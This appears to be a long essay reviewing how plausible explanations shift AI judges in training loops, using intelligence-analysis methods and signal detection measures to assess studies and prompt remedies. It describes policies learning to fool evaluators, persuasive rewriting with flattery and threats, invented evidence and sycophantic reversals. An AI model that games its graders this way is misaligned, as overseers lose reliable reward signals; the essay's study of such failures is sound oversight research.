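Suppose the evaluator looks up the cited passage and finds that it supports the answer for 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not the explanation is fluent. Passing this check would then raise the probability that a fluent answer is right from 0.61 to about 0.88. But if the evaluator rewards answers that pass, the policy may learn to find real passages that only seem to support its wrong answers. If 60% of wrong answers passed, passing would raise the probability only to 0.70. Developers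 therefore have to keep measuring how often right and wrong answers pass this check too.

An evaluator can also set a test that the policy hasn't prepared for. Stech and Elsässer take this idea from R. V. Jones, a wartime British scientific intelligence officer who recommended "experiments" that force an opponent to reveal more. The Americans ran one before the Battle of Midway. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the garrison there report by uncoded radio that it was short of water. Japanese messages then reported that AF was short of water. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards Australia or New Guinea might similarly have revealed that the American carriers had left. An evaluator checking a formula could ask the policy to apply it to a new case whose result the evaluator can calculate separately.

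### When everything looks like deception

A deception hypothesis will often win an ACH table like the tanker analyst's, because it can accommodate almost any evidence and the table doesn't take into account how rare such plots are. Suppose the analyst adds a column for pirates posing as police. The uniforms fit, and so does the media report, because the pirates would have fooled the reporters. The history of piracy and the mechanical problem also fit. With no negative ratings, this hypothesis scores 0 and comes first, ahead of the militia seizure at −1 and the port authority's own explanation, a police inspection, at −2.

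Heuer warned that once an analyst assumes deception, that hypothesis becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation". He thought this had happened at the CIA with Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence whom some suspected of being a plant.

An analyst might say that gaps in a defector's story show he is lying, but also that a story without gaps shows he has rehearsed it. Assigning probabilities makes it harder to claim both. If a false defector's story would have gaps with a probability of 0.8, it would have none with a probability of only 0.2. If gaps are evidence of deception, their absence has to be evidence against it. This works only if the analyst writes down the estimates before hearing the story.

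Whaley's cases show how badly suspicion can go wrong. In ten of them, a country obtained its enemy's detailed plans before an attack. The targets believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and rejected four of the five that were genuine, so they were right once in ten cases. Coin tosses would have been right about five times. Ten cases are few, but Heuer gives a later example. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an attack, but he came and there was no attack.

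According to Heuer, analysts who distrust all the evidence have to rely more on what they already believe. They then dismiss whatever doesn't fit those beliefs, which may be the genuine evidence. A suspicious AI judge could make the same mistake by rejecting a correct answer because it was surprising.

Experiments support his warning. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that neither training nor experience made people better at telling truth from deception, but both seemed to lower their threshold for answering "deceit".

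Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, tested how well people reason about possible deception when they have all the relevant numbers. They asked 180 people to judge whether a suspect was a hitman, starting from a 10% probability that he was. Two inspectors who were normally right 95% of the time reported on him, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, knew the truth and would always lie.

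When both inspectors said the suspect was not the hitman, the probability that they were corrupt should have fallen to about 1%, because honest inspectors would usually say this, while corrupt ones would say it only if he were the hitman. People's estimates rose instead, and only about one in ten said the probability had fallen. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they couldn't both be lying, so the probability should have been zero, but the average estimate was 25%. When both inspectors accused the suspect, the probability should have risen to about 52%, and in this case people's estimates were too low.

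People did better once a forensic expert and an eyewitness had given independent reports. Between 56% and 77% then correctly said whether deception had become more or less likely, whereas about a third would have been right by guessing. Their numerical estimates were still often far off, but the result supports getting evidence from a separate source instead of studying the suspect source more closely.

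A detector can also avoid blanket suspicion by raising an alarm only when it has strong evidence. *Should I Trust You?* describes an AI system that does this in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often betray each other, by using strategic reasoning to detect lies. About 95% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 24% of the lies. That may be a good compromise for warning a player, but it would be a poor one for an evaluator in a training loop, because the policy would earn rewards for the 76% of lies that went undetected.

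### Where the comparison with spies fails

Pope and colleagues define deception as the result of an adversary's deliberate actions. A policy can deceive an evaluator without intending to, because training reinforces whatever the evaluator accepts. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* describes a checklist by the former intelligence analyst Randy Pherson. It covers an opponent's motive, opportunity and means, the opponent's past practices, how easily someone could manipulate the sources, and how good the evidence is. Asking about motive is of little use with a policy, but developers can check which tricks earlier policies learned and which parts of the judge's evidence the policy wrote.

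Signs of persuasion are also weaker evidence against a claim here than in espionage. If an analyst discovers that an enemy staged a piece of evidence, the story it supports becomes doubtful. But a policy learns to make all its answers persuasive, including the right ones, so an evaluator that rejected every answer with signs of persuasion would reject many right answers. The useful rival hypothesis is therefore that the answer is wrong and the explanation makes it look right, not just that the policy is trying to persuade.

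A policy in training also gets far more attempts than a human deception planner. If a trick fools an evaluator once in 10,000 tries, a planner with ten chances has only a 0.1% probability of succeeding at least once. A policy that produces a million such answers during training would succeed about 100 times, and the training algorithm would make the trick more common after each success. The planner also often has to guess what the target believed, while every score gives the policy's training direct information about what the evaluator accepts. Training can therefore lead a policy to regularly exploit a weakness too rare for a planner to find, and using a fixed checklist of warning signs may only train the policy to avoid those signs.

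Developers have some advantages over intelligence agencies. They can save a copy of the policy from before training and compare its explanations with those of later versions. They can also ask the same question many times, which helps to separate an occasional mistake from a learned trick. And they can show a judge the same wrong answer with and without its explanation and count how often the verdict changes, whereas the Japanese navy couldn't replay the weeks before Midway without the fake radio traffic.

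## Measuring how far a plausible explanation moves an AI judge

Researchers can show an AI judge a fixed set of right and wrong answers, first alone and then with explanations, and count how many of each kind it rejects. They can then analyse the two rejection rates with signal detection theory, a statistical method psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. This can show whether the explanations changed how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (its discriminability) or only how readily it rejects answers (its decision criterion).

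### Turning two rates into two measures

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how wrong it looks, and that the judge rejects the answer if this impression passes a threshold. The impressions vary along a bell curve, but wrong answers look more wrong on average. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average wrong answer and the average right one, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies below the midpoint between them, so a judge with a low c accepts answers readily. Both follow from the rejection rates:

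$$d' = z(\text{wrong-answer rejection}) - z(\text{right-answer rejection})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{wrong-answer rejection}) + z(\text{right-answer rejection})\big]$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1 for 84%. For 31% and 16% it gives −0.5 and −1. An invented judge shows how the measures behave:

| | Answers alone | Answers with explanations |
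| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected | 69% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected | 31% | 16% |
| d′ | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 69% | 67% |

This judge separates right from wrong answers as well as before, but its threshold for accepting an answer has dropped, so it now accepts half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy hardly changes because it also accepts more of the right answers. Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are right. If nine in ten are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate.

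### The same answers with different explanations

Cai and colleagues ran this comparison with 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of the questions as well as it could, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. It gave deliberately wrong answers to the other 70, which were easy. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key. They rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections.

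The answers stayed the same while the explanations changed. In one condition, the answers came with the step-by-step reasoning that had produced them, and in another, with a plain justification that the model wrote afterwards. In a third, the model rewrote the reasoning to be persuasive, using 41 techniques that ranged from compliments to threats. The two controls were an empty explanation, which mentioned careful examination but contained nothing about the question, and a mismatched explanation from a different question of the same kind.

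| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

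These are averages over the 14 judges for the 180 main questions. Plain justifications lowered the wrong-answer rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5. The criterion clearly moved towards acceptance. Average discriminability did not clearly change, but that result is less certain. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and a judge with the average rates in the first row has a d′ of only about 0.54, so discriminability could have fallen or risen by a fairly large amount.

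Average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, but one judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate. Without explanations, it rejected 39 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 56 of the 84 right ones, for a total of 95 correct judgments out of 180. With step-by-step reasoning, it rejected only 31 wrong answers but accepted 76 right ones, for a total of 107. Its d′ rose from 0.19 to 0.85. By most standards the explanations made it a better judge, but it also accepted eight more wrong answers, each of which would have earned a reward in a training loop.

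The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation made it accept that answer 36–39% of the time and switch to "definitely correct" 23% of the time. With the empty explanation, these figures were 10% and 7%.

### What moved the judges

The empty explanations made judges slightly stricter, so adding an explanation isn't enough to cause the shift. The text has to support the particular answer. Mismatched explanations moved all 14 judges towards rejection and made them reject more than half of the right answers, even though the image still showed they were right. The judges were apparently grading the explanation as well as the answer.

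Persuasive rhetoric added nothing on average. Three AI models rated how much rhetoric each technique put into the explanations, and the ratings did not correlate with how far the technique lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers. When the rewriting model could see the image, threats lowered that rate by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the technique with the least rhetoric, lowered it by 14.4. A filter that removed flattery and threats would therefore leave most of the problem in place. But the rewriting model was told to keep the original evidence, invent no visual details and stay within 100 words, so the comparison shows only that rhetoric adds little when the evidence stays the same. A policy free to invent evidence, like the one that defended the Belphin answer, might still do better than a plain justification.

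Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. When they answered the 70 easy questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers shown alone, but only 77% of those shown with a persuasive explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about 6 percentage points when explanations were added. Because all the answers in this set were wrong, the results can't show whether the criterion or discriminability changed.

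### The two judges that resisted

Seeing explanations lowered the rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers by about 20 points on average. It lowered the rate by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and raised it for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna both rejected more wrong answers when given plain justifications, but for different reasons. Gemini became slightly stricter when given any text, even the empty explanation, and the content made little difference. Its rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain justifications. Luna became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With plain justifications, it rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer of the right ones, which raised its d′ by 0.50. But the empty explanation also raised its d′ by 0.29, so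 more than half of that gain may have had nothing to do with the content.

A judge's ability to answer the questions doesn't seem to explain whether it resists justifications for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most main questions correctly (73.9%), but its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 7.6 points. Luna resisted on the main questions despite answering only 47.2% of them correctly. Its resistance didn't carry over to a separate set of 120 questions about objects in photographs, where plain justifications lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

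In that second set, the 12 participating judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without explanations and 57.5% of those with plain justifications. When Cai and colleagues added a red box around the object that the answer named, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The judges treated the box as further support, but it proves only that the object is in the picture, and many wrong answers name an object that is there.

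The main experiment put the answer and the explanation in separate fields. Merging them into one response, as a policy would normally write it, increased the effect on six open judges. Explanations then raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20–0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from about 0.14.

The experiment ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning setting, and judges that reason for longer might be harder to mislead. But when the six open judges reasoned step by step before their verdicts, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.10–0.12.

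### Appeals that have no bearing on the answer

Unlike the explanations in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, which argued for an answer, the persuasive remarks tested in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shouldn't affect a mathematics grade at all. The researchers took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with a deliberate error in the arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added remark. The seven kinds of remark included flattery, a claim of expert approval and a suggestion that the judge had approved similar work before.

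The largest reported increase for a single appeal was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average score for one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Among the four judges with detailed results, appeals to consistency with earlier verdicts raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, while appeals for pity did so in only 7. These counts include increases as small as 0.3%, which may be noise. Combining two appeals had a larger effect, up to 10.6% for one judge.

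Larger models were not reliably better at resisting the appeals. Appeals succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than with the 8-billion version, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. But no appeal raised the scores GPT-4o gave by more than 4.2%, and several lowered them. GPT-4o graded more strictly on all six benchmarks when told that most people agreed with the solution.

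The judges' ordinary leniency was a bigger problem than the appeals. Without any appeals, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these faulty solutions between 3.9 and 4.4 points out of 5, although some of that may be fair credit for correct steps. Hwang and colleagues scored only wrong solutions in their main test, so the appeals may have raised the scores of correct solutions just as much. All 14 judges are also old by now, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini.

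### Long reasoning chains

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) concluded that seeing this reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. In the experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, and ten judges saw its answers with or without the reasoning.

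They reported errors as shares of all answers. Dividing these by the share of answers that were wrong or right gives the two rejection rates, and from those d′ and c. For everyday factual questions, of which the small model got only 23% right, the results for three judges are:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning | d′ | c |
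| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 14% | 16%, 4% | 1.02, 0.65 | −0.50, −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | 1.49, 1.40 | −0.62, 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | 1.88, 1.59 | −0.37, 0.64 |

The weak judge, like most judges in the visual experiment, accepted far more answers, both right and wrong. The two strong judges accepted fewer, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 76% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their accuracy rose because they had become stricter and 77% of the answers were wrong, but their discriminability (d′) showed no sign of improving. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same rejection rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74%. The small declines in d′ may be due to chance, because the dataset had only 116 right answers.

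On school mathematics problems, accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%, even though the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 of 30 to 26 of 30. Accuracy still improved because the small model had answered 94% of the problems correctly.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked sound even when the answer was wrong.

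They also made the reasoning read badly by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as a fact about the Earth's orbit, at the start of each chain. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of the answers instead of 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% instead of 24%. Since 45% of the answers in this set were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. A judge that reacts this strongly to disorder rewards a policy for writing smoothly, whether or not its answer is right.

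### When more detail makes judges stricter

Most judges in the visual experiment became more lenient when they saw explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a small experiment with 19 tasks and five judges. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's requirements or failed exactly one. The judge could read customer reviews, one of which always revealed the fault. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked its choice. In the most elaborate version, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed.

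The judges rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no account and 100% when they saw the longest one. But they also rejected more of the right recommendations, 60% with the longest account compared with 39% without one. Discriminability did not fall (d′ was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the longest one). The criterion c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, using the sign convention above, which is the reverse of the article's.

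The reviews in those trials did not name the restaurant they described. The judges often gave this as their reason for rejecting a correct recommendation, and labelling the reviews made such rejections much rarer. With the longest account, Gemma 3-27B rejected 58% of correct recommendations without labels and 30% with them. Even with labels, three of the five judges rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. The rejection rates of the other two, both Claude Opus models, hardly changed.

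The two experiments may be compatible. The accounts in the restaurant tasks said that the assistant had checked each requirement but offered no new evidence. They resembled the empty explanations in the visual experiment, which also made judges slightly stricter. The restaurant judges could also read the evidence against a wrong answer directly, whereas a judge that misreads an X-ray may have little evidence against a confident description of it. If this explains the different results, a policy gains most from a plausible explanation on tasks where the judge finds answers hardest to check. But the experiments also used different judges, tasks and instructions, so the difference could have other causes.

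### Challenges in conversation

A judge may also have to defend its verdict against a reply. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and found cases where another model had reached a different answer. They compared two ways of presenting this rival answer. In one condition, a user's next message gave the rival answer and its full reasoning. In the other, the model saw its own answer and the rival one side by side and chose between them.

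The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time side by side. Only GPT-4o mini was swayed less in conversation. Roughly half of the models' original answers were right, so the researchers could separate harmful changes from useful ones:

| How the model met the rival answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
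| In conversation, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| In conversation, as a flat assertion without reasons | 76% | 93% |

Conversation made the models more likely to change both right and wrong answers. If each change counts as a rejection of the original answer, the average rates give a d′ of about 0.64 side by side and 0.54 in conversation, while the criterion c rises from about −0.18 to 0.15. As with plausible explanations, most of the difference is in the criterion.

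The flat assertion was the most effective challenge even though it contained no argument, probably because models tend to defer to users, which researchers call sycophancy. When the challenge had a neutral tone, including more of the reasoning made it more persuasive. The models adopted the rival answer 24% of the time when they saw only the answer, 43% with half of the reasoning and 56% with all of it. Letting the policy reply to an evaluator's objections therefore creates a risk that comparing the written answers in a fresh session could avoid.

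### What a fair test of a remedy needs

A judge may reject more wrong answers when a developer asks it to list rival explanations before its verdict. The developer still doesn't know whether listing rivals improved the judge, or whether any improvement would last once a policy trains against it.

A fair test has to report rejection rates for right and wrong answers separately, along with d′ and c. If only c has changed, the developer could probably have got the same result by raising the threshold, for example by counting "probably correct" as a rejection. The test also needs enough answers. With 96 wrong answers, a 42% rejection rate has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Comparing verdicts on the same answers reduces the uncertainty, but a small improvement in a single judge could still be luck.

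These rates can be calculated only for questions with known answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used legal disputes that had divided appeal judges, so neither side's answer is clearly right. Researchers can measure how far the verdict in such a dispute depends on which advocate argued each side, but not whether persuasion made the verdict worse. A remedy for tasks like these must first be shown to work on questions whose answers someone can check.

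The experiment also needs a control prompt that uses as much text and computation as the remedy. A judge that lists alternatives reads a longer instruction and writes more before it decides, and either could change its verdicts. The control might ask for an equally long analysis without mentioning alternatives. If the remedy uses three calls to the model, the control should too, perhaps by taking the majority of three ordinary verdicts. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's discriminability rose even when the added text was empty. Without that empty-text control, the researchers might have credited the whole gain to the content of the explanations.

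Finally, the remedy has to be tested against a policy trained to get past it. In the visual experiment, the model that wrote the explanations never received a score from any judge, so it could not learn what judges accept. Cai and colleagues also tried several remedies on those fixed explanations, without a matched control prompt or a trained policy. A better test would train one policy against the ordinary judge and another against the judge with the remedy, for the same number of rounds. It would then check both policies' answers against an answer key hidden from both judges.

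The two kinds of test could give very different results. For example, a remedy might raise the wrong-answer rejection rate on fixed examples from 30% to 60%. After training, the ordinary judge might reject 20% of its own policy's wrong answers and the judge with the remedy 25%, which would reduce the remedy's advantage from 30 percentage points to 5. The two policies' accuracy also matters, because a policy may learn little from a judge that rejects many wrong answers if the judge also rejects right ones. Fixed examples are a sensible first step because testing on them takes much less compute, and a remedy that fails on them is unlikely to do better with a policy trained against the judge.

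## Prompting a judge to weigh alternatives

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. Developers can tell the judge to be careful, to solve the problem itself or to list rival explanations, without a second model or further training. But an instruction adds no evidence, so it can help only by making the judge use something it would otherwise overlook, either in the material it is given or in what it learned during training.

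### Five prompts for one answer

In an invented case, an online shop became slow at 9:05, and a policy has to find the cause from the shop's log. It attributes the slowdown to a software update, because the update went live at 9:00 and changed the code that loads the pages. The log also shows that a sale tripled the number of visitors at 9:00, and that two servers without the update slowed down as much as the rest, so the update is probably not the cause. The policy's explanation leaves out both facts.

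The judge has the log, the answer and the explanation. These five prompts are in order of how much structure they add:

| Prompt | Example | New information it could bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | "The explanation may be persuasive, so be careful." | None |
| Solving first | "Find the cause yourself before you check the answer." | The judge's own answer |
| Questioning the verdict | "Could you be wrong?" | General doubts, such as that timing alone doesn't prove a cause |
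| Arguing the opposite | "Make the best case that the update was not the cause." | Log entries that count against the update |
| ACH table | "List three possible causes and rate every log entry against each." | Rival causes, and the entries that separate them |

With the last prompt, a good judge might produce this table:

| Log entry | Update | Rush of visitors | Database fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
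| The slowdown began at 9:05 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The update changed the code that loads pages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitor numbers tripled at 9:00 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two servers without the update also slowed down | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| The database reported no errors | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **0** | **−1** |

The policy's explanation used only the first two entries, and neither is evidence against a rush of visitors. The servers without the update are the evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations. A judge given only a warning might also notice those servers, but the warning doesn't direct it to them.

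*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much real information helps a judge find errors in written answers, compared with mere suspicion. Without a source text to check the answers against, the judge found 61% of the errors. With the right source it found 92%, and its false alarms on error-free answers fell by about 40%. With a wrong source it found 76%, but its false alarms rose by 69%, so counting only the errors it found would have made the wrong source seem helpful.

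### Warnings and calls for caution

Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of their image judges by adding one of five sentences to the instruction. Two of the sentences warned that the explanation might bias the judge or be persuasive. The other three told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, to work out its own answer first, or to summarise the explanation first. None of the five asked the judge for rival hypotheses.

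These are the average results with persuasive explanations:

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Solve first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
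| Summarise the explanation | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |
| *No explanation shown* | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averaged rejection rates, not by averaging each judge's own d′ and c, so small differences mean little. But discriminability is about 0.5 in every row. The two sentences that clearly raised the rejection rate for wrong answers also raised it for right answers, so they mostly made the judges more suspicious.

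The conservative instruction had the largest effect, but it restored less than half of the wrong-answer rejections lost when judges saw persuasive explanations. It had a similar effect when the judges instead saw the step-by-step reasoning behind the answers. In that case, it raised the wrong-answer rejection rate from 24.1% to 30.8% and the right-answer rejection rate from 9.8% to 13.7%, and d′ stayed at 0.59.

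Extra suspicion helps somewhat when a judge is this lenient. The conservative instruction raised accuracy from about 54% to 56%, as calculated from the average rates for 96 wrong and 84 right answers. Raising the acceptance threshold would probably have improved accuracy as much.

Cai and colleagues describe the result more favourably in their summary, where they report that the conservative instruction increased the acceptance of correct answers by 11%. That figure compares judges that saw both an explanation and the instruction with judges that saw neither. Explanations alone raised acceptance of correct answers from 77.5% to 88.7%, and adding the instruction lowered it to 85.7%.

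Most of the average gain came from two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. The conservative instruction made Gemma 3-12B reject more wrong answers (48.5%, up from 25.8%) but also more right ones (24.8%, up from 9.8%), so its d′ stayed at 0.64. Qwen3-VL-8B got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after the warning about persuasion. It rejected 25.3% of wrong answers, up from 15.7%, but nearly three times as many right ones as before, and its d′ fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

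A more detailed instruction also made little difference. Under it, five judges had to assess correctness, agreement with the image and the quality of the explanation together. With plain justifications, they rejected 35.3% of wrong answers, compared with 33.6% under the ordinary instruction. They rejected 12.8% of right answers under both instructions.

Hwang and colleagues tried a similar warning against the persuasive remarks in their mathematics solutions, telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and to "grade fairly based solely on the quality of the solution". This partly reduced the effect of some remarks, including appeals to pity and to consistency with earlier verdicts, but didn't work against others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the effect larger, because the persuasive remarks then appeared in its reasoning.

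This test used one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and one benchmark, on which no single remark had raised the average score by more than 1.8%, or about 0.06 points on a score of 3.57 out of 5. Effects this small are hard to measure, and reductions in them are even harder. All the solutions were wrong, so the test can't show whether the warning made the judge unfair to correct ones.

A warning can also make a judge discard useful evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges looked for faults in documents using a record that sometimes had gaps. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults they had caught from the text alone. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of these faults again, but false alarms also returned to about their level without any record. The judges seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether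 instead of comparing it with the text case by case.

### Solving the problem first

A judge that solves the problem itself gets something that the policy didn't write, namely its own answer. How much this helps should depend on how often the judge is right, and two judges in the image experiment illustrate this:

| Judge | Questions it answers correctly | Wrong answers rejected, before and after | Right answers rejected, before and after |
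| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 30.8%, 37.4% | 5.2%, 5.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 38.3% | 36.6%, 47.2% | 30.7%, 40.4% |

"Before and after" refers to adding the instruction to solve first. With it, Gemini 3 Flash rejected more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones, as a good remedy should. It did the same when step-by-step reasoning replaced the persuasive explanations. Gemma 3-4B rejected about 10 points more of both, so having its own answers only made it disagree more often. These are two judges picked out of ten, and Gemini's gain was about six of the 96 wrong answers, so the contrast may be partly luck.

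The test also used a weak version of having the judge solve the question first. The instruction was one added sentence in a prompt that still contained the policy's answer and explanation, so the judge could read them before producing its own solution. A stronger version would call the model twice, first with only the question and then with the policy's answer added. Cai and colleagues did ask the judges to answer the questions separately, but only to measure their ability. The 14 judges got 52% right on average, so a judge that rejected every answer different from its own would reject many right ones on questions this hard.

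Asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't replace having it solve the problem independently. When six open judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, they became more lenient, even with no explanation to read. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating rose from 0.56 to 0.62 for wrong answers and from 0.69 to 0.75 for right answers, so the gap between the two stayed at about 0.13. The judges may have used the extra reasoning to find support for the answer they were given.

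### Questioning the verdict

Hills proposes asking a model "could you be wrong?" after it has answered. A model has often learned counter-evidence that it didn't mention in its first answer, and this follow-up may bring it out.

He demonstrates this with GPT-4o in three cases. In one, the model had to assign words to two names and gave "home" to Sara and "career" to John. After the follow-up, it said it had relied on stereotypes. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of an invented organ, and then noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In the third, it explained why people struggle when they have too many options, and only afterwards mentioned that researchers dispute whether this effect exists. A large meta-analysis had put the average effect close to zero.

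Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in three other models. But he reports no accuracy scores, and every case began with an answer he knew to be flawed, so asking "Could you be wrong?" could only help. A judge would also be asked this after correct verdicts, and might abandon some of them. Kim and Khashabi's models gave up most of their right answers when a user simply asserted a different one. Hills's question is milder and suggests no other answer, but a model may still take it as a hint that it made a mistake.

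Asking for several estimates at once is another way to get more than a model's first answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with a weighted average of five estimates that the model wrote in one reply. The tasks covered anchoring, hindsight and other biases found in people. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in a clear direction, and several of these measured a bias itself rather than whether averaging reduced it.

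Only one of the 11 effects clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was harmful. Models learned what had happened in a short story and then rated how likely that outcome was, so the ideal answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10.7 percentage points further from 100% but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4.2 points closer, so a developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

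A small follow-up suggests that the kind of structure matters more than the number of estimates. GPT-4o mini had to work out probabilities from short stories that contained a base rate and some evidence:

| What the model had to write | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| One estimate | 10.9 points |
| Five weighted estimates | 19.3 points |
| One estimate, then five in ascending order | 7.3 points |
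| An explicit update of the starting probability | 6.4 points |

Each condition had only four problems, so the exact figures are unreliable. In a later, larger experiment, asking for weights also increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 points. Jhang asked for more numbers, not rival hypotheses, so the study doesn't test ACH. But a model can give five estimates of the same thing without thinking of any new reason, whereas an explicit update makes it consider what the evidence adds to the base rate.

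### Arguing the opposite

Asking the judge to argue the opposite is more specific than asking whether it could be wrong. It makes the judge search the log again for anything that clears the update. However, it also suggests what the judge should conclude, which is a weakness.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) shows how strongly wording can steer a model. In one of its examples, a user can ask either what evidence supports the view that small doses of the flavouring MSG harm people, or what evidence challenges it. Both questions concern the same facts, but models tend to favour whichever view the question implies, and their accuracy changes with the wording.

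The prompt "Make the best case that this answer is wrong" is leading in the same way. It encourages the judge to invent a fault when the answer is right. A test that contains only wrong answers will miss this problem and make the prompt look excellent, because the prompt leads the judge towards the correct verdict on those answers. Similarly, the students who explained only a negative link between risk-taking and success moved their ratings towards the link they had explained.

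Asking the judge for the best case on each side is fairer. The developer can also vary the order, because a judge may favour the side it argued last. This still doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since a capable model can write a decent argument for almost anything. The judge has to compare the evidence in the two arguments rather than how well they read. Kim and Torr doubt that one fixed correction can work for all prompts, and their remedy combines several internally adjusted versions of the model.

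### A full ACH table

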